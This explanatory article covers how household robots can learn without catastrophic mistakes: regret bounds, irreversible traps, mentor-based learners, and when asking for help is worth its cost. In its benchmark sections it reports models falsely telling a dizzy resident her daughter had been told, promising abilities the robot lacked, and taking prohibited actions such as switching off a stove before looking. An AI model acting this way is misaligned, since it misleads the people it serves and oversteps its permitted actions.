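A log can help a family recover the cost of a crystal glass that a robot breaks, but the family would rather know beforehand that the robot won't break it. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee this, depending mainly on whether the learner can recover from its mistakes and, if it can't, whether it can ask for help.

Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, the reward the best possible behaviour would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. They look for algorithms with *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of attempts. Suppose a robot's regret is 100 points after 10,000 attempts and 1,000 points after a million. Its average regret has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001 points per attempt, so by this standard it is learning well. The standard is reasonable if the robot's mistakes are all minor, such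 as chipping a tumbler, but not if one of them could be starting a house fire.

The usual proofs about exploration assume that irreversible accidents, such as a fire, cannot happen. Some assume that the learner is returned to its starting state after each round of practice. Others assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before anyone had explored them reasonably well. The practice method EES similarly assumes that the robot never gets permanently stuck.

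According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), it can be enough to meet a somewhat weaker condition, that the learner can leave any state and reach the ones that the best policy keeps returning to. A kitchen still meets this condition after a replaceable tumbler breaks, but not after an irreplaceable heirloom does.

### Two buttons that look the same

Suppose a robot finds two identical buttons and has never seen anyone press either. One gives the household a perfect wash every day from then on, worth one point a day. The other floods the kitchen and wrecks the robot, which earns no points after that.

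If the robot presses the left button with probability p, its expected loss over T days is pT points if the left button is bad and (1 − p)T points if the right one is. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, so no method of choosing can guarantee an average loss below half a point a day. Pressing neither button loses a full point every day. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such inescapable states traps and notes that they make sublinear regret impossible without further assumptions, even when the learner has only a few possible environments to distinguish.

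More computing power would not help, because the robot has no evidence about which button is which. Asking one question would help if somebody in the house knows.

### Why enough exploration is eventually fatal

A more forgiving goal is also dangerous. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A robot that has pressed the bad button already meets this standard, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

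*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any way to get itself destroyed.

The proof starts by showing that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything over and over. Suppose the agent tries something 50 times and then gives up. Some possible environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far but would give maximum reward forever after the 51st try, and the agent would never become optimal there. If each try has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With ε at 1%, the chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 tries and less than 1% after 500.

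The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and that the real environment does not offer near-maximum rewards forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed course of action would destroy it with probability at least ε, it will eventually be destroyed. If such situations stop arising before it is destroyed, it counts as incapacitated.

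The proof does not depend on the event being destruction. If the event is breaking the crystal, the theorem implies that an asymptotically optimal robot either breaks the crystal or loses all access to it. A good lock on the cupboard removes that access and leaves the robot able to do everything else the family wants.

This result is about endless exploration, so it doesn't imply that a robot practising for a few months will wreck the kitchen. A robot using EES stops practising a skill that no longer improves, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think stopping can be sensible. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tested it, although he worried he might be missing out.

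An agent called Mentee leaves its exploring to a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

They also tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. However, only its exploration is safe, so Mentee could still walk into a trap while doing what it believed was best.

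### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ignore ordinary reward in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and consider only how to avoid an irreparable mistake. At each of T steps, the learner observes a situation x, such as a particular glass in front of a half-full rack. It then either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do.

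Each step has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened already. The learner never sees this number, because in real life we find out only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly when payoffs are multiplied together. If a robot makes 120 attempts in a night and each has a payoff of 0.999, meaning a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe that night is 11%. Regret here is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as T grows.

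The learner also needs some way to apply one answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. So if the mentor has shown the robot how to place one tumbler, doing the same with a very similar tumbler is almost as safe as asking again.

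That is still not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, left or right. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, and the wrong one is most dangerous in the middle of a section. The correct action can therefore change from one section to the next without breaking local generalization, so a learner can't use an answer about one section to infer the correct action in another. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions still has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and gets about half of those wrong.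 It takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The positive result therefore requires the mentor to follow a rule from a class that the learner knows and that has limited complexity. One measure of this complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. Suppose the mentor uses the top rack for glasses shorter than some height h. Rules of this kind can put any single glass on the top rack or keep it off, but none can keep a short glass off and put a taller one on, so the VC dimension is 1.

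If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a small part of the possible range. If an adversary can choose the order in which they arrive, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. The height rule doesn't meet this stricter requirement, because the adversary can keep presenting glasses with heights closer and closer to h.

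### Why asking works

The learner in the proof keeps a weight for each candidate rule. At random times it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the rules that gave a different answer. The rest of the time it picks a rule according to the weights. Before taking the action that rule proposes, it finds the most similar situation in which it has seen the mentor take that action. If that situation is further than a threshold δ from the current one, it queries the mentor.

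The weights keep down the number of mistakes, where a mistake is any action that differs from the mentor's. The distance check limits the extra risk from each mistake to L × δ, because of local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose δ so that the total extra risk shrinks as T grows. If one number is enough to describe each situation, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes roughly 100 mistakes over a million steps. Each adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the total extra risk is about 1%. Over a billion steps, the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes, but the total extra risk falls to 0.1%.

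The number of queries grows more slowly than T, so the *query rate*, the share of steps on which the learner asks, falls towards zero. In the same example, the upper limit is about 100,000 questions in a million steps, or one in ten. Bringing that down to one in a hundred takes a million times as many steps, by which time the learner may have asked ten billion questions. The learner may therefore keep asking indefinitely even though its query rate vanishes, and the rate may fall too slowly for a family to notice much difference in their lifetimes.

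### Learning a task with no second chances

A robot that never touches a glass won't break one, but it also can't load the glasses into the dishwasher for the family. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can also earn high reward when it has only one attempt and some of its actions are irreversible, a question Plaut and colleagues had previously left open.

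In this setting, nobody resets the scene, some states are unreachable from others, and the learner may never see the same state twice. The learner is judged by comparing its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would press the good button and the robot presses the bad one, the reward lost on every following day counts against the robot, even though it could still qualify as asymptotically optimal.

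The proof builds up the result in three stages:

- It begins with an ordinary algorithm that sees the correct action at every step, and lets it learn from only a random sample of steps. Fewer answers mean more mistakes, by an amount the proof can calculate.
- It adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm from each mistake.
- It shows that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The learner never sees the payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that represent the chance of moving into particular states. The robot therefore ends up in much the same states as the mentor would, and mostly does what the mentor would do there.

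The average gap between the robot's reward and the mentor's approaches zero, as does the query rate, but both shrink very slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a state. With n numbers, the upper bound on the query rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table applies this bound to a robot making 120 attempts a night, again without the constants, so only the pattern matters.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Questions per 100 attempts, over one year | Questions per 100 attempts, over ten years |
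|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 20 |
| 10 | 62 | 55 |
| 50 | 90 | 88 |

Describing a glass's shape, wetness and position, and the state of the rack, would probably take more than three numbers. But the results are upper limits for a learner that starts with no knowledge, and a home robot arrives with a lot of training. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data could improve the limits significantly. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a state is.

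### When nobody answers

Both theorems assume that the mentor answers every query, so they do not apply to a robot practising while the family sleeps. The obvious fix is for the robot to treat silence as a no and leave the glass on the counter.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that has no mentor but can always abstain. Abstaining scores zero, while acting can gain at most one point but lose any amount. The learner already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and the policy's results change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

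Liaw and Plaut show that caution is necessary, because a learner that acts on the first step whatever it sees can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their algorithm abstains when a situation's unfamiliarity exceeds a limit. Within the limit, it groups similar situations and keeps acting in each group until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. This gives sublinear regret, but the limit is strict. A robot planning ten times as many attempts can go only about 2.3 units further from what it knows. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because there is no safe place to start.

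A robot can therefore still do some practice without a mentor. One that is good with tumblers could practise on slightly different tumblers all night and leave the stemmed glasses for the morning. But it would learn by making mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, so the family has to be willing to lose some tumblers. Doing nothing also has to be safe, which it is when the glass is on the counter but not when the robot is holding it upside down over the rack.

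### When the person gives a poor answer

The guarantees only limit the robot's risk relative to the mentor's, so they offer little reassurance when the mentor's own risk is high. Suppose an owner placing glasses by hand has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each attempt. At 120 attempts a night, the chance of a catastrophe over a year is about 35%. A robot that is nearly as safe as the owner could have a slightly higher chance and still meet the guarantee.

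The theorems also assume a mentor with one fixed policy, but in a family, one parent may put wine glasses in the top rack while the other washes them by hand. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, allow for several mentors. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a huge loss. Once it regularly receives high rewards, it avoids anything new because it has little to gain and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls too low, and also at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

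A proof shows that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. It also shows that if a danger is simple enough to describe, the agent never causes it on its own initiative before a mentor has. No computer can run this agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment. Still, the result shows that a robot's mentors don't all need to be equally good. They do all need to be safe, since the agent may copy whatever any of them does.

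A mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger either. In all these proofs the mentor takes or demonstrates an action, whereas an owner giving live permission has to judge an action the robot has proposed. Judging can be harder, since an owner who has always lifted glasses by the bowl may never have thought about what happens when a gripper squeezes the stem, and may approve it. Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto when the mentor can reliably spot risky actions, because it interrupts the learner less, but they doubt that mentors can do so in many complex environments. The proofs therefore support asking the owner to show how to load an item more than asking for permission to load it.

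### When similar glasses need different treatment

Local generalization is the assumption most likely to fail for the crystal, because the robot's cameras may not distinguish it from a tumbler. In that case the robot would treat the situation as familiar and wouldn't ask for help, even with an expert awake in the next room.

Without this assumption, the learner can be sure of matching the mentor's safety only if it makes no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that this is impossible with a limited query rate, even for a class of rules with finite VC dimension.

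However, the assumption can hold for any description of the situation, not just the camera image, as long as the description separates the two glasses and the robot can measure distance in it. A family could make the difference visible by keeping the crystal on its own shelf or putting a coloured band round each stem. The robot would then find the glass unfamiliar and ask.

If the family can't make the difference visible, or nobody will be awake to answer, they can still put the crystal out of reach. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a home so that a child exploring it can break an arm but not a neck. In a kitchen with only plastic cups and cheap tumblers, where the robot can't start a fire or a flood, it can recover from nearly all its mistakes, and the ordinary guarantees for trial and error become reasonable again.

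## How a robot decides whether to ask first

The learners in those proofs ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar enough, regardless of how much the question bothers the person or how little is at stake. A family would soon switch off a robot that interrupted dinner to ask about every new plastic cup. A home robot has to weigh the annoyance of each question against the harm that asking might prevent.

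### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a robot is about to make one attempt. The attempt has a probability *p* of causing harm, the harm would cost *L*, and the average benefit, in work done and practice gained, is *B*. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

B − p × L

If the robot asks first, the person catches a bad attempt with probability *q* and refuses it. The question has an interruption cost *c*. It also loses some value *d*, because the answer takes time and the person will sometimes refuse an attempt that would have gone well. The expected value is then

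B − (1 − q) × p × L − c − d

(This assumes that a bad attempt brings no benefit, so refusing one loses nothing.) Subtracting the first value from the second shows that asking is better than going ahead when

q × p × L > c + d

The left side is the average harm that the question prevents, and the right side is what the question costs.

The table applies this to two invented cases. In the first, the robot could load an heirloom glass worth $200, with a 5% chance of breaking it and a benefit of $8. In the second, it could load a plastic cup, with a 1% chance of doing $10 of damage, mostly to things the cup might knock over, and a benefit of 8 cents. In both, the person catches 80% of bad attempts, and a question costs 50 cents in total.

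| | Heirloom glass | Plastic cup |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without asking (p × L) | $10.00 | 10 cents |
| Harm the question would prevent (q × p × L) | $8.00 | 8 cents |
| Cost of the question (c + d) | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Value of going ahead without asking | −$2.00 | −2 cents |
| Value of asking first | $5.50 | −44 cents |
| Value of leaving the object alone | 0 | 0 |

The robot should ask about the heirloom glass, because a question that takes 50 cents' worth of a person's attention prevents $8 of expected harm. It should not ask about the cup, because the question would take the same attention but the other amounts are a hundredth as large, so asking would prevent only 8 cents of expected harm.

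The inequality only compares asking with going ahead, so the robot must also check whether either is better than doing nothing. Loading the cup loses 2 cents on average, so the robot should leave it on the counter. If the benefit were 11 cents instead of 8, the robot should load the cup without asking. Doing nothing can also be best when questions are expensive. If asking about the heirloom cost $7, asking would still be better than going ahead, but the family would lose $1 on average.

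The result also depends heavily on *q*. An owner who taps "yes" from the office without looking at the photograph catches almost no bad attempts. In the heirloom case, the robot should leave the glass alone if the owner would catch fewer than a quarter of them.

One answer may also cover several attempts. If an answer about the plastic cup worked equally well for nine similar cups, asking would gain 54 cents, slightly more than the question costs.

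### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of weighing whether to ask in this way is older than home robots. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's incoming email and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the person was too busy to answer, the program apologised and disappeared.

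Horvitz compares acting with not acting by giving a value from 0 to 1 to each of four outcomes, which depend on whether the program acts and whether the person wanted it to. The two choices have equal expected value when the probability that the person wants the program to act equals a threshold, *p\**. Above that threshold, the program should act.

Suppose a robot sees a half-full glass on the table, and someone may still be drinking from it. Let *g* be the probability that the person has finished. Clearing a finished glass is worth 1, and leaving it is worth 0.4 because someone has to clear it later. Leaving an unfinished drink is worth 1, and taking it away is worth 0. The expected value of clearing the glass is *g*, and the expected value of leaving it is 0.4*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 − 0.6*g*. These are equal at *g* = 0.625, so a robot that couldn't ask should clear the glass if it is more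 than 62.5% sure the person has finished.

If the robot can ask, with a penalty of 0.1, and the answer is always right, then asking is worth 0.9 whatever *g* is. The robot should therefore leave the glass alone if *g* is below about 17%, clear it if *g* is above 90%, and ask in between.

LookOut accounted only for uncertainty about what the person wanted. A robot may correctly identify what a family wants and still drop a glass, so it also has to estimate its own chance of failure.

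### Estimating the chance of harm

A robot can estimate *p* by counting its past failures, as the practice method EES does to estimate competence. It can also compare several trained versions of its policy and treat disagreement as a warning, as the Fleet-DAgger software does. Or it can prompt a language model to rate its confidence.

Counting is the easiest of these to check, but it takes many attempts when the stakes are high. If asking costs 50 cents and the person catches 80% of bad attempts, the robot should stop asking about the $200 heirloom only when *p* falls below 0.5 / (0.8 × 200), or about 0.3%. To be 95% confident of that from counting alone, it would need about 960 attempts in a row without a breakage. For the plastic cup, the threshold is 6.25%, and 47 in a row would be enough.

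A robot deciding whether to ask before handling an heirloom glass has to rely on its record with cheaper glasses, because no family will let it handle the heirloom 960 times to find out whether it can do so safely. That record could be misleading if the heirloom has a thinner stem, and a policy update can immediately make the record out of date.

A robot can use a language model's stated confidence without making any practice attempts, but that confidence may have little to do with how often the model is right. One way to address this is to measure how the model's confidence relates to its mistakes before relying on it.

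### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with a method called KnowNo. Their main example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for an action not on the list.
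2. The model chooses among the letters, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences would work badly, because their probabilities depend on their length.
3. The software removes every option whose score is below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a set of examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the cut-off so that 341 of the 400 correct options score at or above it. If that score happened to be 0.12, and the robot gave the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, both would remain and the robot would ask. (The researchers set the cut-off slightly lower than this, which keeps more options, so that they could be 99% sure of reaching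 the target with their particular 400 examples.)

If new situations come from the same mix as the examples, the correct option will be among those kept at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because a worse model leaves more options, which makes the robot ask for help more often. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases using Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, it needed help in 86% of cases to reach the same accuracy.

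The kitchen test also shows that the guarantee does not cover physical mistakes. The robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, just above its target, but completed only 76% of the tasks because its arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Without any help, it chose correctly 62% of the time and completed 51% of the tasks. Asking helped a lot, but KnowNo's questions were about what the person meant, so they could not prevent a bad grip. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the robot can carry out the actions it proposes, sees the objects correctly and gets honest answers.

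The guarantee is also an average over situations, and it counts every wrong choice equally, so a robot could meet an 85% target while making most of its mistakes with the crystal. Nor does the 85% figure distinguish between two failures that can follow when the correct option has been cut. If several wrong options remain, the person can stop the robot, but if only one remains, the robot carries it out without asking.

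In a home, the examples would have to resemble that household's requests. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Most families would not do that much work before using a new appliance. The number of questions is also a problem. At the rate at which KnowNo asked for help in the kitchen, an owner willing to answer three questions an evening would reach that limit after four or five tasks.

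A better model would probably reduce the number of questions, though perhaps not by much. With a version of PaLM 2 that had extra training to follow instructions, the robot was left with fewer options on average but still asked 67% of the time. Some ambiguity comes from the request itself, because even a perfect model can't reliably predict a preference the owner hasn't mentioned.

### Asking before something that cannot be undone

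A robot using KnowNo asks when an instruction is ambiguous, even if a wrong guess would do no harm. A robot could instead ask when a mistake would be irreversible. This fits the inequality, because *L* is small for mistakes the robot can easily fix.

To use this rule, the robot has to identify states it can't get out of. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to do this with a method called PAINT. When a robot calls for help, a person resets the scene and labels some of the states the robot passed through as reversible or irreversible. A classifier learns from these labels, and the robot's policy learns to treat irreversible states as worse than any others.

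The labelling takes little work. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find it by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. A recording of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels. The robot needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels in total for a task where an arm moves a mug around a table, and 124 resets and about 2,100 labels for a peg insertion task. Xie and colleagues report up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods, but they tested only in simulation.

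A robot using PAINT would ask for help too late in a household, though. It asks when its classifier estimates less than a 50% chance that the current state is reversible, so it would ask only after knocking a mug off the table. The classifier also learns from examples of irreversible states, so the robot has to cause some accidents to train it. In a simulated maze, learning improved when the robot moved at random after its classifier indicated that it was stuck, because this produced more examples. In a household, a robot standing among broken glass should keep still.

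A robot could ask before acting if it applied such a classifier to the state it expects the action to produce. A good time to do this would be just before the gripper opens, when the LEASH safety system pauses to check the scene, provided the robot can hold the glass safely while it waits for an answer.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of social judgement that includes a rule about reversibility. The test has 750 scored episodes in simulated homes, where a model directs a robot and simulated residents respond to it. When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot may ask or make one reversible, low-risk attempt. If a resident asks for "that box over there" and there are two boxes, the robot can bring one and, if it is wrong, put it back and bring the other. A second wrong attempt fails the episode. The robot must ask before throwing anything away, changing a device's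 settings or touching anything private.

Bringing the wrong box has a high *p* but a tiny *L*. The robot has a 50% chance of being wrong, but if a mistake wastes 20 cents' worth of time, asking prevents at most 10 cents of expected harm. KnowNo would probably ask anyway, because both boxes would pass its cut-off.

Current models handle this kind of ambiguity fairly well. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of the best model from each of six providers, and ambiguous instructions were among the three skills with the highest pass rates, all around 88%. That still leaves about one ambiguous instruction in eight handled wrongly. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 83.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the 100 safety episodes, at 86%. The simulator leaves out motor control, so a high score is not evidence that a model can recognize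 when its grip might fail.

Some failures happened because nobody heard the robot. In one episode, a woman in a wheelchair felt shaky and dizzy while her daughter was in a bedroom. Several models called the daughter from the kitchen or living room, where she couldn't hear them, and two then told the woman that her daughter knew. Weaker models often wrote a reply without speaking it. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, said nothing aloud in 463 of the 750 episodes. A robot can only get live permission if someone hears the question, so it should treat a question as unanswered until it hears a reply.

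### Acting before looking

An alarm gives a robot much less information about what a person wants than an instruction does. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models respond to household alerts in a simulated house with a robot, cameras and connected appliances. The same smoke alarm could mean a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident cooking dinner or a faulty sensor. Switching off the stove was correct in the first two cases, but counted as a failure if it interrupted the resident's cooking.

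Each model attempted 20 tasks twice, and together the models failed 122 of 240 episodes. The most common problem, in 59 episodes, was that an object or part of the house ended up in the wrong state. In 42 of the failures, the model did something the task prohibited, such as shutting off the water because a watering can had spilled. In 16, it missed an intervention that the task required.

For smoke and leak alarms, the table shows how often each model intervened by switching off the stove or the water main.

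| Model | Intervened in real hazards (of 6) | Intervened in harmless or false alarms (of 8) | Median time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 8 | 0.5 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 | 22.7 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 | 24.8 seconds |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 | 16.9 seconds |

The three fastest models issued 39 of their 40 commands before taking any picture. When a resident was cooking, GPT-6 Astra switched off the stove at once and identified the cook about 15 seconds later. It had time to look first, because the overheating pan does not ignite until 170 seconds after the alarm. Sonnet and Qwen always took a picture before intervening, but still intervened in most of the harmless cases.

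A robot that is unsure might reasonably switch off the stove immediately, even if it interrupts several dinners for each fire it prevents, because the cook can turn the stove back on but a fire can destroy the kitchen. ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring counts an unnecessary intervention and a missed emergency as one failure each, despite their different consequences. The results therefore show that the models often acted without evidence, but not that acting quickly would do more harm overall.

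Gemma, by contrast, often failed to act when it needed to. It took no prohibited action in the main test, but in all its runs in that house it made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off the water for a real leak. In ten other simulated homes, however, it took prohibited actions in 15 of 174 episodes, and it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included that task. A manufacturer that tested a robot in only one house could easily misjudge how it would behave in others.

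Telling the models what each action cost did not help. In a single run of the 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 10 with the costs shown and 12 without them, while Gemma passed 10 with them and 11 without. When Astra could see the costs, it found the laundry still in the dryer and notified the resident instead of unloading it, calling this "the best inexpensive option". These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to expect a model to apply the ask-or-act inequality correctly just because its instructions include *c*. A separate program could do the arithmetic, although it would still need good estimates of *p* and *L*.

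### The confident mistake

Bad estimates do the most damage when they make the robot too confident to ask. Suppose the robot mistakes the $200 heirloom for a $2 tumbler and estimates a 1% chance of breaking it. It calculates that asking would prevent only 1.6 cents of expected harm, so it goes ahead, when asking would really have prevented $8. Neither the robot nor the family could detect the mistake from the calculation, because the arithmetic is correct.

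KnowNo can fail in the same way if only the wrong option survives the cut-off, and PAINT can fail if its classifier was not trained on anything like the accident that is about to happen. Better models do not remove the problem either, because they can still overestimate what the robot can do and so give it no reason to ask for help. In LUDIUS, Kim and colleagues examined how six leading models failed on requests beyond the robot's abilities. In every failure, the model's reply claimed or implied an ability that the robot lacked. When a resident asked the robot to make sure she stopped what she was doing at 10:20, all six models replied with a promise to come and tell her, although the robot had no alarm or timer.

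The robot could ask about some attempts at random, however confident it is, as the learner in the catastrophe-avoidance proof does. Suppose it asks about one attempt in 50, the owner recognises the heirloom glass 80% of the time, and each attempt with it has a 5% chance of breaking it. If the robot keeps practising with the heirloom, a question will save it only about 25% of the time. Asking about one attempt in ten would raise that to about 63%, but the owner would have to answer 12 questions for every 120 attempts, nearly all of them about ordinary tumblers.

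## What questions cost the people who answer them

In the heirloom example, a question cost the family 50 cents. Leaving aside the value of the attempts the question delays or prevents, that is 90 seconds of somebody's time at $20 an hour, though tapping "yes" on a phone takes only a second or two.

Suppose the owner is writing an email when her phone buzzes. She might spend 10 seconds picking up the phone, 20 seconds looking at the photograph and working out what the robot is asking to do, and 60 seconds getting back into the email. (These numbers are invented.) If she had been getting up to make coffee anyway, she would have lost only the first 30 seconds, or about 17 cents.

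Answering many questions can also make an owner less careful. An owner who has said yes to 40 questions about tumblers may say yes to one about the crystal without looking, so each question about a tumbler can make later questions less useful.

### Asking during a chore or after it

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured some of these burdens with a system that teaches a household robot about people's belongings. The person wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When they pick up a mug, the software looks for information the robot lacks about it and might ask aloud what they usually drink from it.

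The software gives each gap in the robot's knowledge two scores from 0 to 2, one for how closely it relates to what the person is doing and one for how useful filling it would be in later chores. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the gap with the highest result, or asks nothing if every result is zero. The formula has no term for how busy the person is.

In the study, 18 people each put away three boxes of five everyday objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. They taught the robot a different way with each box, and the researchers varied the order. In one round, the participants decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished tidying and stepped away from the table. In the third, it asked while they tidied. The robot could ask up to three questions per object, or 15 per round.

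After each round, participants rated several burdens on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is worse. The *p* value is the probability of differences at least this large if the three ways of teaching were equally burdensome.

| Average rating | Person led | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task | *p* across all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 | 0.546 |
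| Keeping track of what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.003 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 | 0.003 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 | 0.096 |

Questions during the task scored highest for interruption, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. A direct comparison between questions during and after the task gave *p* = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter threshold of about 0.017 that corrects for comparing three pairs. It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that questions during the task interrupt people more. Overall workload did not differ significantly either, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest difference.

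Even so, 11 of the 18 participants most preferred being asked questions during the task. Five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to lead. One participant accepted the interruptions because they meant not having to worry later about having left something out. Another had moved on to other objects while the slow software was still asking about the first one, so a faster system might interrupt less.

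The participants were 19 to 33 years old and had to pretend the objects were their own. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show whether people would still welcome the questions after a month. Hu and colleagues also did not measure how accurate the answers were.

The robot in the study asked about belongings. Requests for permission are probably more annoying, partly because each answer is useful for less time. "That's my coffee mug" may help the robot for years, but permission for one attempt with one glass helps for only a few minutes. The robot in the study could also carry on without an answer, whereas a robot asking permission has to wait for one.

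The advantage of asking during a task may not apply to unattended practice either. The participants found it easy to answer because they were looking at the object or holding it. An owner who gets a question at the office has to picture the kitchen and remember which glass is which. This is more like answering afterwards, which had the worst score for recall.

People found it burdensome to work out for themselves what the robot needed to know. This result carries over most clearly to advance permission, because a family writing rules for night-time practice has to do the same work. They may never think to mention the loose wheel on the dishwasher rack unless the robot asks about the rack.

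### Waiting for a good moment

A robot could burden people less by asking its questions when they are free. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, tested this with 42 people who built wooden structures in a mock factory. A mobile robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building tasks. The researchers invented excuses for two breaks, such as a broken tablet, so the robot would sometimes find people resting on a couch.

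The robot's approaches were timed in one of three ways, with 14 participants for each. In the first group, it approached at random times. In the second, a model used sensor data on posture, face direction, nearby objects and other clues to estimate whether the participant was free. In the third, an observer watched the robot's video and decided when it should approach.

| | Random timing | Model | Human choice |
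|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait when the participant was busy | 17 seconds | 46 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Average wait when the participant was free | 19 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Interruptions that came during building | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Median number of requests ignored | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median rating for timing and consideration (out of 10) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

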